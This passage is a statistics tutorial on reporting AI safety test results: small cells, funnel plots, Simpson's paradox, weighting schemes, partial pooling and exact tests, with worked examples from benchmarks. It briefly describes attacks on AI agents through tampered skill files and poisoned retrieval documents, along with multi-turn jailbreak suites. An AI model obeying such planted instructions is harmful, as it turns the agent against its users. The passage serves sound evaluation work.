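Zhou and colleagues' narrower interval for a fixed set would have no width here, because it depends on the variation between runs of the same task, and the three runs of every task agreed. That is too narrow, since a task with three clean runs may still fail one time in ten. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives intervals for fixed problem sets that keep their coverage for any number of runs and problems. In Ye's simulations, a bootstrap that treated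 each problem's observed success rate as its true rate had too little coverage in 41 of 135 settings.

Ye also shows that repeated runs on a fixed set of problems can establish a minimum for the share that a model can ever solve, but no useful maximum, because a problem with no successes so far may still have a small chance of one. The same is true of the share of prompts that can ever cause a failure in a safety test. The observed failures prove that the share is at least 1 in 20, but clean runs on the other 19 tasks can't rule out that they all sometimes fail.

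## Small and unequal cells

Safety tables rarely have cells of equal size because some kinds of prompt are easier to write than others. Removing duplicates can make the sizes more unequal. The smallest cells tend to show the best and worst rates even if every cell has the same true rate. The overall rate can also mislead a reader who compares two systems.

### Why the extremes sit in the smallest cells

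At a true failure rate of 3%, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 4.9 percentage points for a cell of 12 trials and 1.0 point for a cell of 300. The 12-trial cell has no failures 69% of the time (0.97^12), one failure 26% of the time, and two or more 5% of the time. Its observed rate cannot be near 3%, because a single failure gives a rate of 8.3%. The 300-trial cell has no failures only about once in 9,300 tests, and its observed rate is between 1.3% and 5.0% in 96% of tests.

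If a table has ten cells of 12 trials and ten of 300, all with a true failure rate of 3%, the lowest and highest observed rates will both belong to 12-trial cells about 97% of the time. A reader who ranked the cells would wrongly conclude that the system was safest on some of the small categories and most dangerous on others.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people made this mistake with real data. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West, and so are the counties with the highest rates. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might conclude that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the county from the lowest group to among the highest.

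Schools show the same pattern. Wainer and a colleague found that, among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, the smallest 3% had 12% of the 50 best reading results and 18% of the 50 worst. The first figure alone seemed to support the expensive campaign then under way to break up large schools. In North Carolina, the smallest tenth of schools won the state's top award for improvement 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1% of the time, according to figures from the economist Alex Tabarrok on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005).

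An extreme rate in a small group can be real, and one of Wainer's own examples of noise is weak. An insurer ranked the 200 largest US cities by the average number of years between a driver's accidents, and none of the ten largest cities was among the ten safest or the ten least safe. That would happen about a third of the time even if city size had no effect. The smaller cities on the list also had well over 100,000 people. If the insurer covered only 6,500 drivers in such a city, and each had an accident every ten years, it would record about 650 accidents a year, give or take 4%. Chance can't produce a range from 5 years in Newark to 14 in Sioux Falls. A small cell can explain an extreme rate only if the formula allows a deviation that large.

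AI safety tables often have much smaller cells. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and agent software on 155 attacks. In each attack, the user's request is harmless, but the attacker has tampered with the instructions and files that the agent loads to carry it out. The attacks fall into 30 categories of 4 to 7 attacks each. The failure rate is exactly 0% or 100% in 54 of the 180 cells with 4 or 5 attacks (30%), but in only 9 of the 90 cells with 6 or 7 attacks (10%).

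Part of that difference is real. Three of the five-case categories account for 22 of the 54 extreme cells, because almost every system resisted almost every attack in them. Without those categories, the share of extreme cells is 21%, still twice that of the slightly larger cells. A single extreme cell is also weak evidence of the true rate. The exact 95% interval is 0% to 60% for 0 failures in 4 cases and 40% to 100% for 4 failures in 4, so even these opposite results are compatible with the same true rate.

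Jin and colleagues also ran 60 of the cases three times with one system. The total number of failures was stable, at 25, 25 and 29. In the ten cases about data leaking into outputs, the counts were 2, 6 and 6, so the failure rate was 20% in the first run and 60% in the other two. The researchers therefore call their category results "observed-pattern diagnostics" and print each count with its denominator.

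### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows which cells differ from the rest by more than chance would explain, given their size. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended it for comparing hospitals and similar institutions, and it has become a standard method in Britain's National Health Service. The analyst plots each cell's observed rate against its number of trials, draws a horizontal line at the overall rate, and adds curves marking the range expected from chance, which narrows as cells grow. According to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, the usual limits are two and three standard deviations, or about 95% and 99.8%.

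For small cells with few failures, it is better to compute the limits from the binomial distribution. With an overall rate of 3%, they are:

| Trials in the cell | Counts inside the 95% limits | Counts inside the 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 to 2 (0% to 16.7%) | 0 to 3 (0% to 25.0%) |
| 50 | 0 to 4 (0% to 8.0%) | 0 to 6 (0% to 12.0%) |
| 300 | 4 to 15 (1.3% to 5.0%) | 1 to 19 (0.3% to 6.3%) |

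A 12-trial cell with 2 failures is therefore unremarkable, although its rate is more than five times the overall one. A 300-trial cell with a rate of 7% is above both upper limits and deserves investigation. A cell with no failures falls below the lower 95% limit only if it has at least 122 trials, so no smaller cell can show that a system is unusually safe in that category.

The limits assume that all cells share one true rate. The true rates of different tasks usually differ, and with enough trials almost every cell would fall outside the funnel. Spiegelhalter's method can allow for a normal amount of variation between institutions. If the true rates of the cells vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread of a 300-trial cell rises from 1.0 to 2.2 points, while that of a 12-trial cell barely changes, from 4.9 to 5.3. The limits then run almost parallel for large cells.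 The analyst should estimate this variation without letting a few very dangerous cells inflate it, or the limits will widen enough to include those cells.

### When the overall rate points the wrong way

In an invented comparison, a developer tests an old and a new model on three kinds of task. The exact 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Task type | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4/200 = 2.0% (0.5% to 5.0%) | 0/40 = 0% (0% to 8.8%) |
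| Coding | 12/40 = 30.0% (16.6% to 46.5%) | 40/160 = 25.0% (18.5% to 32.4%) |
| Medical | 1/10 = 10.0% (0.3% to 44.5%) | 0/10 = 0% (0% to 30.8%) |
| All trials | 17/250 = 6.8% | 40/210 = 19.0% |

The pooled rate, which is all failures divided by all trials, is almost three times as high for the new model, even though the new model has the lower observed rate on every kind of task. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because the pooled rates mainly reflect which tasks each model received. Most of each model's failures were on coding tasks, which make up 76% of the new model's trials but only 16% of the old model's.

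To compare the models, the analyst has to give both the same mix of tasks. Each cell rate gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the weighted rates are summed. An equal-weight average gives each of the three cells a weight of one third. A standardized rate uses some chosen mix, such as the 240 finance, 200 coding and 20 medical trials that the two models had between them. For the old model, that gives

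(240 × 2% + 200 × 30% + 20 × 10%) / 460 = 14.5%

| Weighting | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, each model's own mix | 6.8% | 19.0% |
| Equal weights | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Combined task mix | 14.5% | 10.9% |

The new model's observed rate is lower in every row, so its weighted average is also lower for any weights, provided they are the same for both models.

None of this establishes that the new model is safer. If its true rate on finance tasks were 2%, like the old model's observed rate, it would still have a 45% chance of no failures in 40 trials. If its true medical rate were 10%, it would have a 35% chance of no failures in 10. On coding, the two intervals overlap almost completely. The standard error of a standardized rate is the square root of the sum, over all cells, of

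weight² × r(1 − r) / n

where r is the cell's observed rate and n its number of trials. With the combined mix, the difference between the models is 3.7 points and its standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could easily account for it. The table shows only that the alarming pooled figures are no evidence that the new model is worse.

#### Which categories to use

Splitting the trials by category helps only if the categories depend on the prompts and not on what the model did. Jin and colleagues give a second set of failure rates for only the cases where the agent fully completed the user's task. Over all 155 cases, the agent program Codex failed 42% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 34% with MiniMax-M2.7. Among completed tasks the order reverses, with 23 failures in 66 for GPT-5.5 (35%) and 12 in 27 for MiniMax-M2.7 (44%).

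This reversal is no reason to prefer GPT-5.5, because the second comparison uses a different set of completed tasks for each model, and 27 is a small number. The researchers computed the restricted rates to show that attacks can succeed without disrupting the user's work, and the rates do show this. But restricting the rates to completed tasks also makes the cells even smaller. Another agent program, Claude Code, had a failure rate of 100% with MiniMax-M2.7 on attacks involving outputs, but this was based on only 3 completed tasks. Over all 27 cases of that kind, the rate was 37%. Jin and colleagues warn readers about the 100% figure.

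### Choosing the weights

The pooled rate is the right summary when the cell sizes reflect actual use, as they do in a random sample from an agent's logs. Equal weights would then give rare categories too much influence. In a hand-assembled test, the cell sizes don't reflect actual use, so the pooled rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in actual use.

An equal-weight average gives the failure rate for a randomly chosen task when every category is equally likely. It suits a test meant to cover a list of risks that all matter, but the result depends on how someone drew up the list. If the developer in the invented example split coding into "web" and "data" tasks, each with the same failure rate that coding had, the old model's average would rise from 14.0% to 18.0% without any change in its behaviour.

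A standardized rate estimates how often each system would fail if both faced the same stated mix of tasks. The combined mix of the two tests is convenient for comparison but doesn't match anyone's actual use. A bank and a hospital considering the same model should each apply their own mix, which they can do if the table gives the counts in every cell. The weights should therefore be chosen by whoever decides on deployment, such as the deployer or a regulator. They should choose them before seeing the results, because an analyst who chooses afterwards can often determine which system ranks higher. If some failures are much worse than others, the decision-maker may also want to weight by severity, but the result is then an index of harm rather than a failure rate.

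The choice between averaging suites equally and pooling their results also matters when cells are large. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains chat models to write down a decision to comply or refuse before they reply, and tests them on harmful requests spread over several turns. Its five test suites have 516, 785, 500, 1,400 and 537 dialogues. The paper's summary figure is the equal-weight average of the suites' failure rates, which is 53.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B model. Pooling the dialogues would give 44.9%, because the largest suite, CoSafe, holds 37% of them and is by far the easiest, with a failure rate of 17.4%.

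The weighting can also change a ranking. On Llama 3.1 8B, the equal-weight failure rate is 39.4% for SDGO, an earlier training method, and 39.5% for one of Ma and colleagues' prompts used without training. The pooled rates reverse the order, with 33.7% for SDGO and 32.7% for the prompt. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the two are best treated as tied.

Missing scores in the same data could also change the mix of suites by accident. The researchers scored the untrained Llama model on only 300 of the 537 dialogues in MHJ, a suite of human-written attacks and the hardest of the five for that model. Pooling the scored dialogues would underweight this suite and give the model a failure rate of 32.2%, apparently better than SDGO's 33.7%. Weighting its suite rates by the full suite sizes gives 34.1%, which is worse than SDGO. The equal-weight average that Ma and colleagues report avoids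 this problem because each suite keeps its weight however many of its dialogues are scored.

#### The price of equal weights

Equal weights protect a small cell from being swamped, but they also pass its noise into the average. In the invented table, the medical cell holds 10 of the old model's 250 trials. Before weighting, the three cells have these variances:

| Old model's cell | r(1 − r)/n | Share of the average's variance |
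|---|---|---|
| Finance, 4/200 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Coding, 12/40 | 0.0053 | 37% |
| Medical, 1/10 | 0.0090 | 63% |

The medical cell has 4% of the trials but accounts for 63% of the variance of the equal-weight average. One more medical failure would raise that average by 3.3 percentage points, but the pooled rate by only 0.4. The standard error of the average is 4.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the pooled rate.

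The new model, by contrast, has no failures in its finance and medical cells, so the formula treats both rates as known exactly. All the variance comes from the coding cell, and the standard error is only 1.1 points. This would give an interval of 6.1% to 10.6% around the average of 8.3%, which is too narrow given that the medical cell has only 10 trials. If the true finance and medical rates were 2% and 10%, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

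A cautious tester can compute an upper limit for each cell and average them. Each of the three cells gets a third of the allowed 5% chance of error, so each needs a one-sided 98.3% limit. For the new model, these limits are 9.7% for finance, 33.1% for coding and 33.6% for medical, which average 25.5%. The chance that any of the three is too low is at most 5%, and if none is, their average can't be too low either. The method is conservative because it allows for all three cells showing unusually few failures at once, but the gap between its 25.5% limit and the usual formula's 10.6% shows how much uncertainty that formula leaves out.

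### Adding trials and merging cells

The best remedy for a cell with too few trials is to run more, preferably with new prompts. Often, though, dividing the same number of trials more evenly is enough. If the old model's 250 trials had been split almost equally, with 83 or 84 for each task type, the same observed rates would give the equal-weight average a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 4.0. The ideal division gives each cell trials in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the cell's failure rate. That would mean about 39 trials for finance, 128 for coding and 83 for medical. An equal split is a good default because the ideal division lowers the standard error only slightly more, to 1.9 points, and requires knowing the rates in advance.

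Testers should choose which cells get more trials based on cell size, not results. Suppose many cells of 12 trials all have a true rate of 3%, and a tester who wants to "check the failures" adds 100 trials to each cell that had at least one. The rates in those cells fall to just under 4% on average, while the other 69% of cells stay at zero because they get no more trials. The equal-weight average of the table would then be about 1.1%, little more than a third of the true rate.

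If new prompts are too expensive, the tester can merge cells. *Reliability of Estimates*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for users of a national health survey, suggests combining age groups or several rounds of the survey when samples are too small. A safety tester could similarly combine subcategories of fraud. The tester should set the rule in advance and base it only on cell sizes, for example "merge any category with fewer than 30 trials into its parent". A tester who merges after seeing the results can hide a cell with a high failure rate by combining it with a large cell that has a low one.

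Even a good rule for merging cells can combine categories with very different failure rates. SkillSafetyBench groups its 30 categories into six domains of 25 to 27 cases. In the domain covering knowledge sources and supply chains, the average failure rate over the nine systems is 20%. But attacks that plant false material in the documents an agent searches succeeded in 26 of 45 runs (58%), while attacks that try to shape the model's behaviour through poisoned training-style data succeeded in none of 45. Neither figure is precise, because each set of 45 runs consists of the same five cases given to nine systems, but 20% still describes neither category well. The tester should report the merged rate, which is more precise, and keep the original counts in an appendix or data file.

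### Minimum cell sizes

Statistical agencies have long had to decide when a cell is too small to print. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has used one set of rules for all its reports since 2017. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, base them on the sample size and on the width of the exact 95% interval, adjusted for clustering where necessary:

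| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 people, or an effective sample size below 30 | Suppress |
| Interval 30 points wide or more | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and more than 1.3 times the rate itself | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and at most 1.3 times the rate | Print |
| Interval at most 5 points wide | Print |
| No events, or nothing but events, with the other criteria met | Send to a human reviewer |

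In print, an asterisk replaces a suppressed percentage, as CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* explains.

In the invented table, these rules would suppress both medical cells, which have only 10 trials. The old model's finance cell passes easily, with an interval 4.5 points wide, and so does the new model's coding cell. The old model's coding cell barely passes, with an interval 29.97 points wide. The new model's clean finance cell has an interval 8.8 points wide, and comparing that width with the rate would mean dividing by zero, so the cautious course is to withhold the percentage. A clean cell needs 72 trials before its interval is at most 5 points wide, which clearly qualifies it for the human reviewer. Only the coding row would then have a printed rate for both models, so the table would no longer show that the new model is "lower in every row".

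Every suite that Ma and colleagues used is large enough to report under the rules. In SkillSafetyBench, every category and domain has fewer than 30 cases, so the rules would permit reporting only each system's total.

The NCHS rules would need changes for safety testing. The limit on relative width is strict for low rates, which are often the ones of interest. Two failures in 100 trials give an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, more than three times as wide as the rate, so NCHS would suppress a result that many safety readers would find useful. The minimum sample size can also hide evidence of danger by replacing an estimate with an asterisk. With 5 failures in 12 trials, the exact interval is 15% to 72%, which is imprecise but rules out a low failure rate with reasonable confidence.

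Parker and colleagues explain that many NCHS reports have no room for standard errors or intervals, so an automatic rule has to protect readers from unreliable figures. A safety table that includes intervals may not need such a rule. The NCHS standards also let authors keep an unreliable estimate if they flag it, in reports where someone evaluates each figure individually. For a safety table with intervals, a reasonable adaptation is to print the count and interval in every cell, and to leave cells with fewer than 30 effective trials out of rankings, charts and claims about the best or worst category. The threshold of 30 is a convention, and a cell just above it can still have a very wide interval.

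### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each cell's rate towards the overall rate, and moves small cells' rates further than large cells'. It is a compromise between treating every cell separately, which gives noisy rates, and pooling everything, which hides real differences. Wainer traces the idea to Kelley's equation, which gives the best estimate of a true value by moving the observed value towards the mean of its group. The equation is named after Truman Kelley, who wrote on educational measurement in the 1920s.

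The simplest version adds imaginary trials to every cell. If the prior is worth m trials at a rate of μ, the estimate for a cell with x failures in n trials is

(x + m × μ) / (n + m)

Suppose the prior is equivalent to 50 trials with a 3% failure rate, or 1.5 failures. For a cell with 1 failure in 12 trials, the estimate is (1 + 1.5)/(12 + 50), or 4.0%, compared with the observed 8.3%. The cell's data get 12/62, or 19%, of the weight, and the prior gets the rest.

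| Count | Observed rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0/12 | 0% | 2.4% |
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 4/12 | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| 9/300 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 30/300 | 10.0% | 9.0% |

The value of m is an assumption about how much the true rates differ between cells. If they vary with a standard deviation of s, then m is μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1. A prior worth 50 trials at 3% implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the prior would be worth only about 7 trials, and the estimate for a cell with 1 failure in 12 trials would move from 8.3% to 6.4%. An analyst with many cells can estimate s from the table by measuring how much more the observed rates vary than chance would explain. The mixed models that NIST applied to benchmark questions do something similar within a regression. With only three or four cells, s can't be estimated precisely, and the analyst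 should show results for several values of m.

Partial pooling can hide a high failure rate in one cell. A system that fails a third of the time on one kind of task might show 4 failures in 12 trials, and the table would report 8.9%. The method assumes that the cell resembles the others, and a safety tester can't take that for granted. The intervals depend on the same assumption, and most of their apparent gain in precision comes from the prior. For 1 failure in 12, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.7% to 10%, whereas the exact interval runs from 0.2% to 38.5%.

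The objection is a good reason never to print the pooled estimate alone or use it to clear a cell for release. It is a weaker argument against using the method, because the tester can see from the raw count when the assumption has failed. For 4 failures in 12, the exact interval is 9.9% to 65.1%, which excludes the pooled estimate of 8.9%. At a true rate of 3%, 4 or more failures would occur only about 3 times in 10,000, so the cell is also outside the 99.8% limits of the funnel plot. The tester should then treat it as a separate problem and run more trials there. Partial pooling also errs toward caution more often than the objection suggests, because it raises the estimate from 0% to 2.4% in the many small cells with no failures.

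The method can't reveal a high failure rate that didn't show up in the trials. If the true rate in a 12-trial cell is 30%, there is an 8.5% chance of seeing one failure or none. The pooled estimate will then be 4.0% or lower, and nothing in the table will mark the cell as unusual. The unpooled rate would also be far too low, at most 8.3%. Only more trials in that cell can expose the problem.

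## Testing whether two conditions differ

In a hypothetical comparison, an agent fails in 10 of 100 trials when its instructions include a safety reminder and in 22 of 100 when they don't. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of 0.03. If the reminder made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such tests. Many readers who saw only the exact 95% intervals for the two failure rates, 4.9% to 17.6% and 14.3% to 31.4%, would conclude that the reminder may have done nothing, because the intervals overlap.

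### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose two independent rates have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its rate, so the intervals just touch when the rates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference between the rates is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. It is less than 2s because the two estimates are seldom both off by their full margins in opposite directions. When the intervals just touch, the rates are therefore 3.92/1.41 = 2.77 standard errors apart, giving a p-value of about 0.006. A difference can be significant at the 5% level even when the intervals overlap by up to almost 30% of their width.

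Analysts often judge whether two conditions differ by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The practice was so common that Schenker and Gentleman (2001) compared it with the standard test in *On judging the significance of differences*. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists it as a misreading of confidence intervals.

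Using shorter intervals can make comparison by eye roughly accurate. In simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to a test at the 5% level. The 84% figure assumes that the two standard errors are similar. If one cell has 20 trials and the other has 2,000, with similar rates, the matching level is about 93%, so no single level suits a table of unequal cells.

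If two independent 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. One rate falling outside the other's interval is not enough. For example, a rate of 18 in 100 lies just above the interval for 10 in 100, but Fisher's test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.15.

### Fisher's exact test

Suppose the agent fails in 0 of 20 trials with the reminder and 4 of 20 without it. If the reminder has no effect, the four failures are equally likely to fall on any four of the 40 trials. There are C(40, 4) = 91,390 ways to choose four trials, and C(20, 4) = 4,845 of them lie entirely in the group without the reminder. The probability of this result is therefore 4,845/91,390, or 5.3%. Having all four failures in the other group would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 10.6%.

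In general, with m failures in total, the probability that k of them fall in the first group is

P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, m − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

The two-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) over every k that is no more probable than the observed count. For 0/20 against 5/20, it is 2 × 15,504/658,008, or 0.047. A single extra failure brought the p-value below 0.05, which is a good reason to report the p-value and not just "significant".

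Fisher's test is conservative. With four failures in total across two groups of 20, no split can be significant at the 5% level, because even a split of four to zero has a p-value of 0.106. If both conditions have a true failure rate of 10%, Fisher's test on two groups of 20 raises a false alarm only 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. This caution makes the test more likely to miss real differences.

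Fisher's test is conservative because it treats the total number of failures as fixed, when the tester fixes only the number of trials in each condition. In 1945 the statistician George Barnard proposed a test that allows the total to vary. The tester assumes that both conditions share some failure rate and, from the 441 possible results of two groups of 20, adds up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the observed one. The tester repeats this for every possible shared rate and takes the highest total as the p-value. The usual modern version ranks results by the difference between the two conditions' failure rates divided by its standard error. R. D. Boschloo's test, from 1970, works the same way but ranks results by their Fisher p-values, and it never gives a higher p-value than Fisher's test.

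For 0/20 against 4/20, Fisher's test gives 0.11, Boschloo's about 0.06 and Barnard's about 0.04. In SciPy:

```python
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact, boschloo_exact, barnard_exact

# One column per condition: failures on top, safe trials below.
table = [[0, 4],
         [20, 16]]

fisher_exact(table)[1]          # 0.106
boschloo_exact(table).pvalue    # about 0.06
barnard_exact(table).pvalue     # about 0.04
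```

The last two functions treat the column totals as fixed, so the layout matters. Swapping rows and columns leaves Fisher's p-value unchanged but gives wrong answers for the other two.

Defenders of Fisher's test reply that the total number of failures carries almost no information about the difference between conditions, so an analyst should treat it as fixed. They attribute the test's apparent conservatism to applying a rigid 5% threshold to whole-number data. That is a fair point about interpreting p-values, but a tester who uses a threshold will miss more real differences with Fisher's test than with an unconditional test such as Boschloo's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 20%, Fisher's test needs 60 trials per condition and Boschloo's needs 52.

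The choice of test can also change a published conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, discuss a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 survived for a day on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054 and an exact unconditional test gives 0.028, so only the second result is significant at the 5% level. An unconditional test is the better default for safety comparisons because it still limits the false alarm rate and misses fewer real increases in danger. As with intervals, the tester must choose the method before seeing the counts.

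Duplicate trials distort these tests, just as they distort intervals. If a tester ran each of the 20 prompts three times and always got the same result, the counts would become 0/60 and 12/60, and Fisher's p-value would drop from 0.11 to 0.0003.

### The size of the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. The textbook interval, which here is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has the same faults as it does for a single rate. In 1998 Robert Newcombe proposed an interval built from the Wilson interval of each rate. If the observed rates are r₁ and r₂, their Wilson limits are L₁, U₁, L₂ and U₂, and d = r₂ − r₁, then

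lower limit = d − √((r₂ − L₂)² + (U₁ − r₁)²)

upper limit = d + √((U₂ − r₂)² + (r₁ − L₁)²)

For 10/100 and 22/100, the Wilson intervals are 5.5% to 17.4% and 15.0% to 31.1%. The difference is 12 points, with a lower limit of 12 − √(7.0² + 7.4²) = 1.8 points and an upper limit of 12 + √(9.1² + 4.5²) = 22.1 points. The reminder probably helps, by somewhere between about 2 and 22 points.

The Agresti–Caffo interval is simpler. It adds one failure and one safe trial to each condition, then uses the textbook formula. Here the rates become 11/102 and 23/102, which gives an interval of 1.7 to 21.9 percentage points.

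Fagerland and colleagues calculated the coverage of these and other intervals. When both rates are close to 0 or 100%, no method does well in small samples, but the Agresti–Caffo interval becomes acceptable at about 30 trials per condition and Newcombe's at about 40. Both work for groups of unequal size, while the textbook interval gets worse. Fagerland and colleagues found that an exact interval devised by Agresti and Min was better still at extreme rates, though it requires special software. Another option is a Bayesian interval, which did well in comparisons that Bowyer and colleagues simulated.

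*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, is a good example of such reporting. Responses fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases when the model followed the intended adaptation policy, and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference is 6.9 points, with a Newcombe interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points and a Fisher's p-value of 0.116. The paper treats the imbalance as a source of hypotheses and doesn't claim that the policy reduces safety. The interval is also a reason not to dismiss the result, since it includes a large increase in the failure rate.

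#### When a ratio is better

A difference can be hard to interpret when failures are rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is only 0.3 percentage points, but it means four times as many failures. A ratio is also more likely than a difference to carry over to another setting. A safeguard that cuts failures from 20% to 10% on deliberately hard prompts can't cut them by 10 points in ordinary use, where the rate might be 0.1%, but it might still halve them. That is an assumption the developer should check. A decision-maker still needs the difference to count the extra failures in a million uses.

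The simplest interval for a ratio works on the logarithmic scale. With x₁ failures in n₁ trials and x₂ in n₂, its limits are the observed ratio multiplied and divided by

exp(1.96 × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂))

For 10/100 and 22/100, the ratio is 2.2 and the factor is 2.0, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.4. The formula fails if either count is zero. Fagerland and colleagues prefer Koopman's method, which handles zeros, but they warn that its coverage can be too low when the groups are unequal in size and the rates are small.

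When failures are rare and both conditions have the same number of trials, the exact interval for a single rate can also be used to compare them. Suppose one model fails 2 times in 2,000 and another 8 times in 2,000. If their true rates are equal, each of the 10 failures is equally likely to come from either model. The second model has 8 of the 10, and the exact interval for that share is 44.4% to 97.5%. Dividing each limit by the first model's corresponding share (44.4/55.6 for the lower one) gives an interval for the ratio of the second model's failure rate to the first's, from 0.8 to about 39. The data are compatible with equal failure rates and with the second model failing 39 times as often. The logarithmic formula gives 0.85 to 19, and its upper limit is too low.

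### The same prompts in both conditions

Testers often run both conditions on the same prompts. Fisher's test then loses useful information because it ignores the pairing. Prompts that fail in both conditions or in neither don't help to show which condition is worse, so the exact McNemar test uses only the discordant prompts, which fail in exactly one. If the conditions have the same failure rate, a discordant prompt is equally likely to have failed in either. The test computes the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

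Suppose that 2 prompts fail only with the reminder and 14 only without it. The probability of 2 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is (1 + 16 + 120)/65,536, or 0.2%. Doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.004. In SciPy this is `binomtest(2, 16).pvalue`. The totals of 10/100 and 22/100 are compatible with several different splits:

| Failed both times | Failed only with the reminder | Failed only without it | Exact McNemar p-value |
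|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 0.050 |

In the middle row, the overlap is about what chance would produce, and the p-value is close to Fisher's 0.033. The same hard prompts tend to cause failures in both conditions, as in the top row, so pairing usually makes the comparison more sensitive. An analyst can't recover the split from two published rates, so authors need to report the discordant counts.

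If b and c are the discordant counts and n is the number of prompts, the standard error of the paired difference is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the top row, the standard error is 3.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about 4.5 to 19.5 points. In the bottom row, the standard error is 5.5 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 23 points.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses the exact McNemar test to compare unsafe labels on shared prompts. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue that nobody should use the exact test because it is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference, its false-alarm rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm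 rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their medical examples, with discordant counts of 1 and 7, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. For the bottom row of the table, the mid-p test would lower the p-value from 0.050 to 0.035.

The evidence for mid-p is strong, but its performance isn't guaranteed outside the scenarios tested. A developer who claims that a new safeguard works should use the stricter exact test. Mid-p is better for a tester checking whether an update made a system more dangerous, because missing a difference would do more harm in that case.

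Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the paired design on a large scale in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. They had pairs of language models reply to the same 10,000 forum posts and used the exact McNemar test to compare, for example, how often the replies hedged. They left out any comparison with fewer than 20 discordant pairs. This rule doesn't bias the results, because the total number of discordant pairs doesn't indicate which condition did worse. But it would be too strict for a small safety test. It would exclude the example above, which has discordant counts of 2 and 14, even though six discordant prompts that all point the same way are enough to give a p-value of 0.03.

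The McNemar test requires one result per prompt in each condition. If a tester ran each prompt several times, the natural extension is to compute the difference in failure rate for each prompt, then randomly flip the signs of these differences thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

### How many trials a comparison needs

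When two conditions have similar failure rates, the standard error of the difference is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). This factor is 0.225 for 20 and 2,000 trials and 0.224 for 40 and 40. Comparing 20 trials with 2,000 is therefore about as precise as comparing 40 with 40, although it uses 25 times as many trials. Adding more trials to the large cell, however many, would not make the comparison more precise than 40 against 40. Dividing the 2,020 trials evenly would reduce the standard error to about a fifth. With the 20 and 2,000 split, if the true rate is 20% in the small cell and 10% in the large one, Fisher's test will detect the difference only about three times in ten.

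With equal groups and different prompts in each, a tester needs about 430 trials per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, and about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%. Public safety datasets rarely reach these sizes. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on a subset of as few as 40 or 50. They argue that the resulting noise prevents reliable comparisons between systems, but concede that a small set can be enough when an effect is large.

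As an example, they re-examined OpenAI's claim that its o1 model improved on existing models in two ways at once, by complying with fewer harmful requests and refusing fewer harmless ones. They estimated the counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 274/313 | 247/313 | 0.004 |
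| XSTest (harmless requests) | 232/250 | 222/250 | 0.12 |

They concluded that the public datasets alone could not support the double claim, although OpenAI's larger internal tests did.

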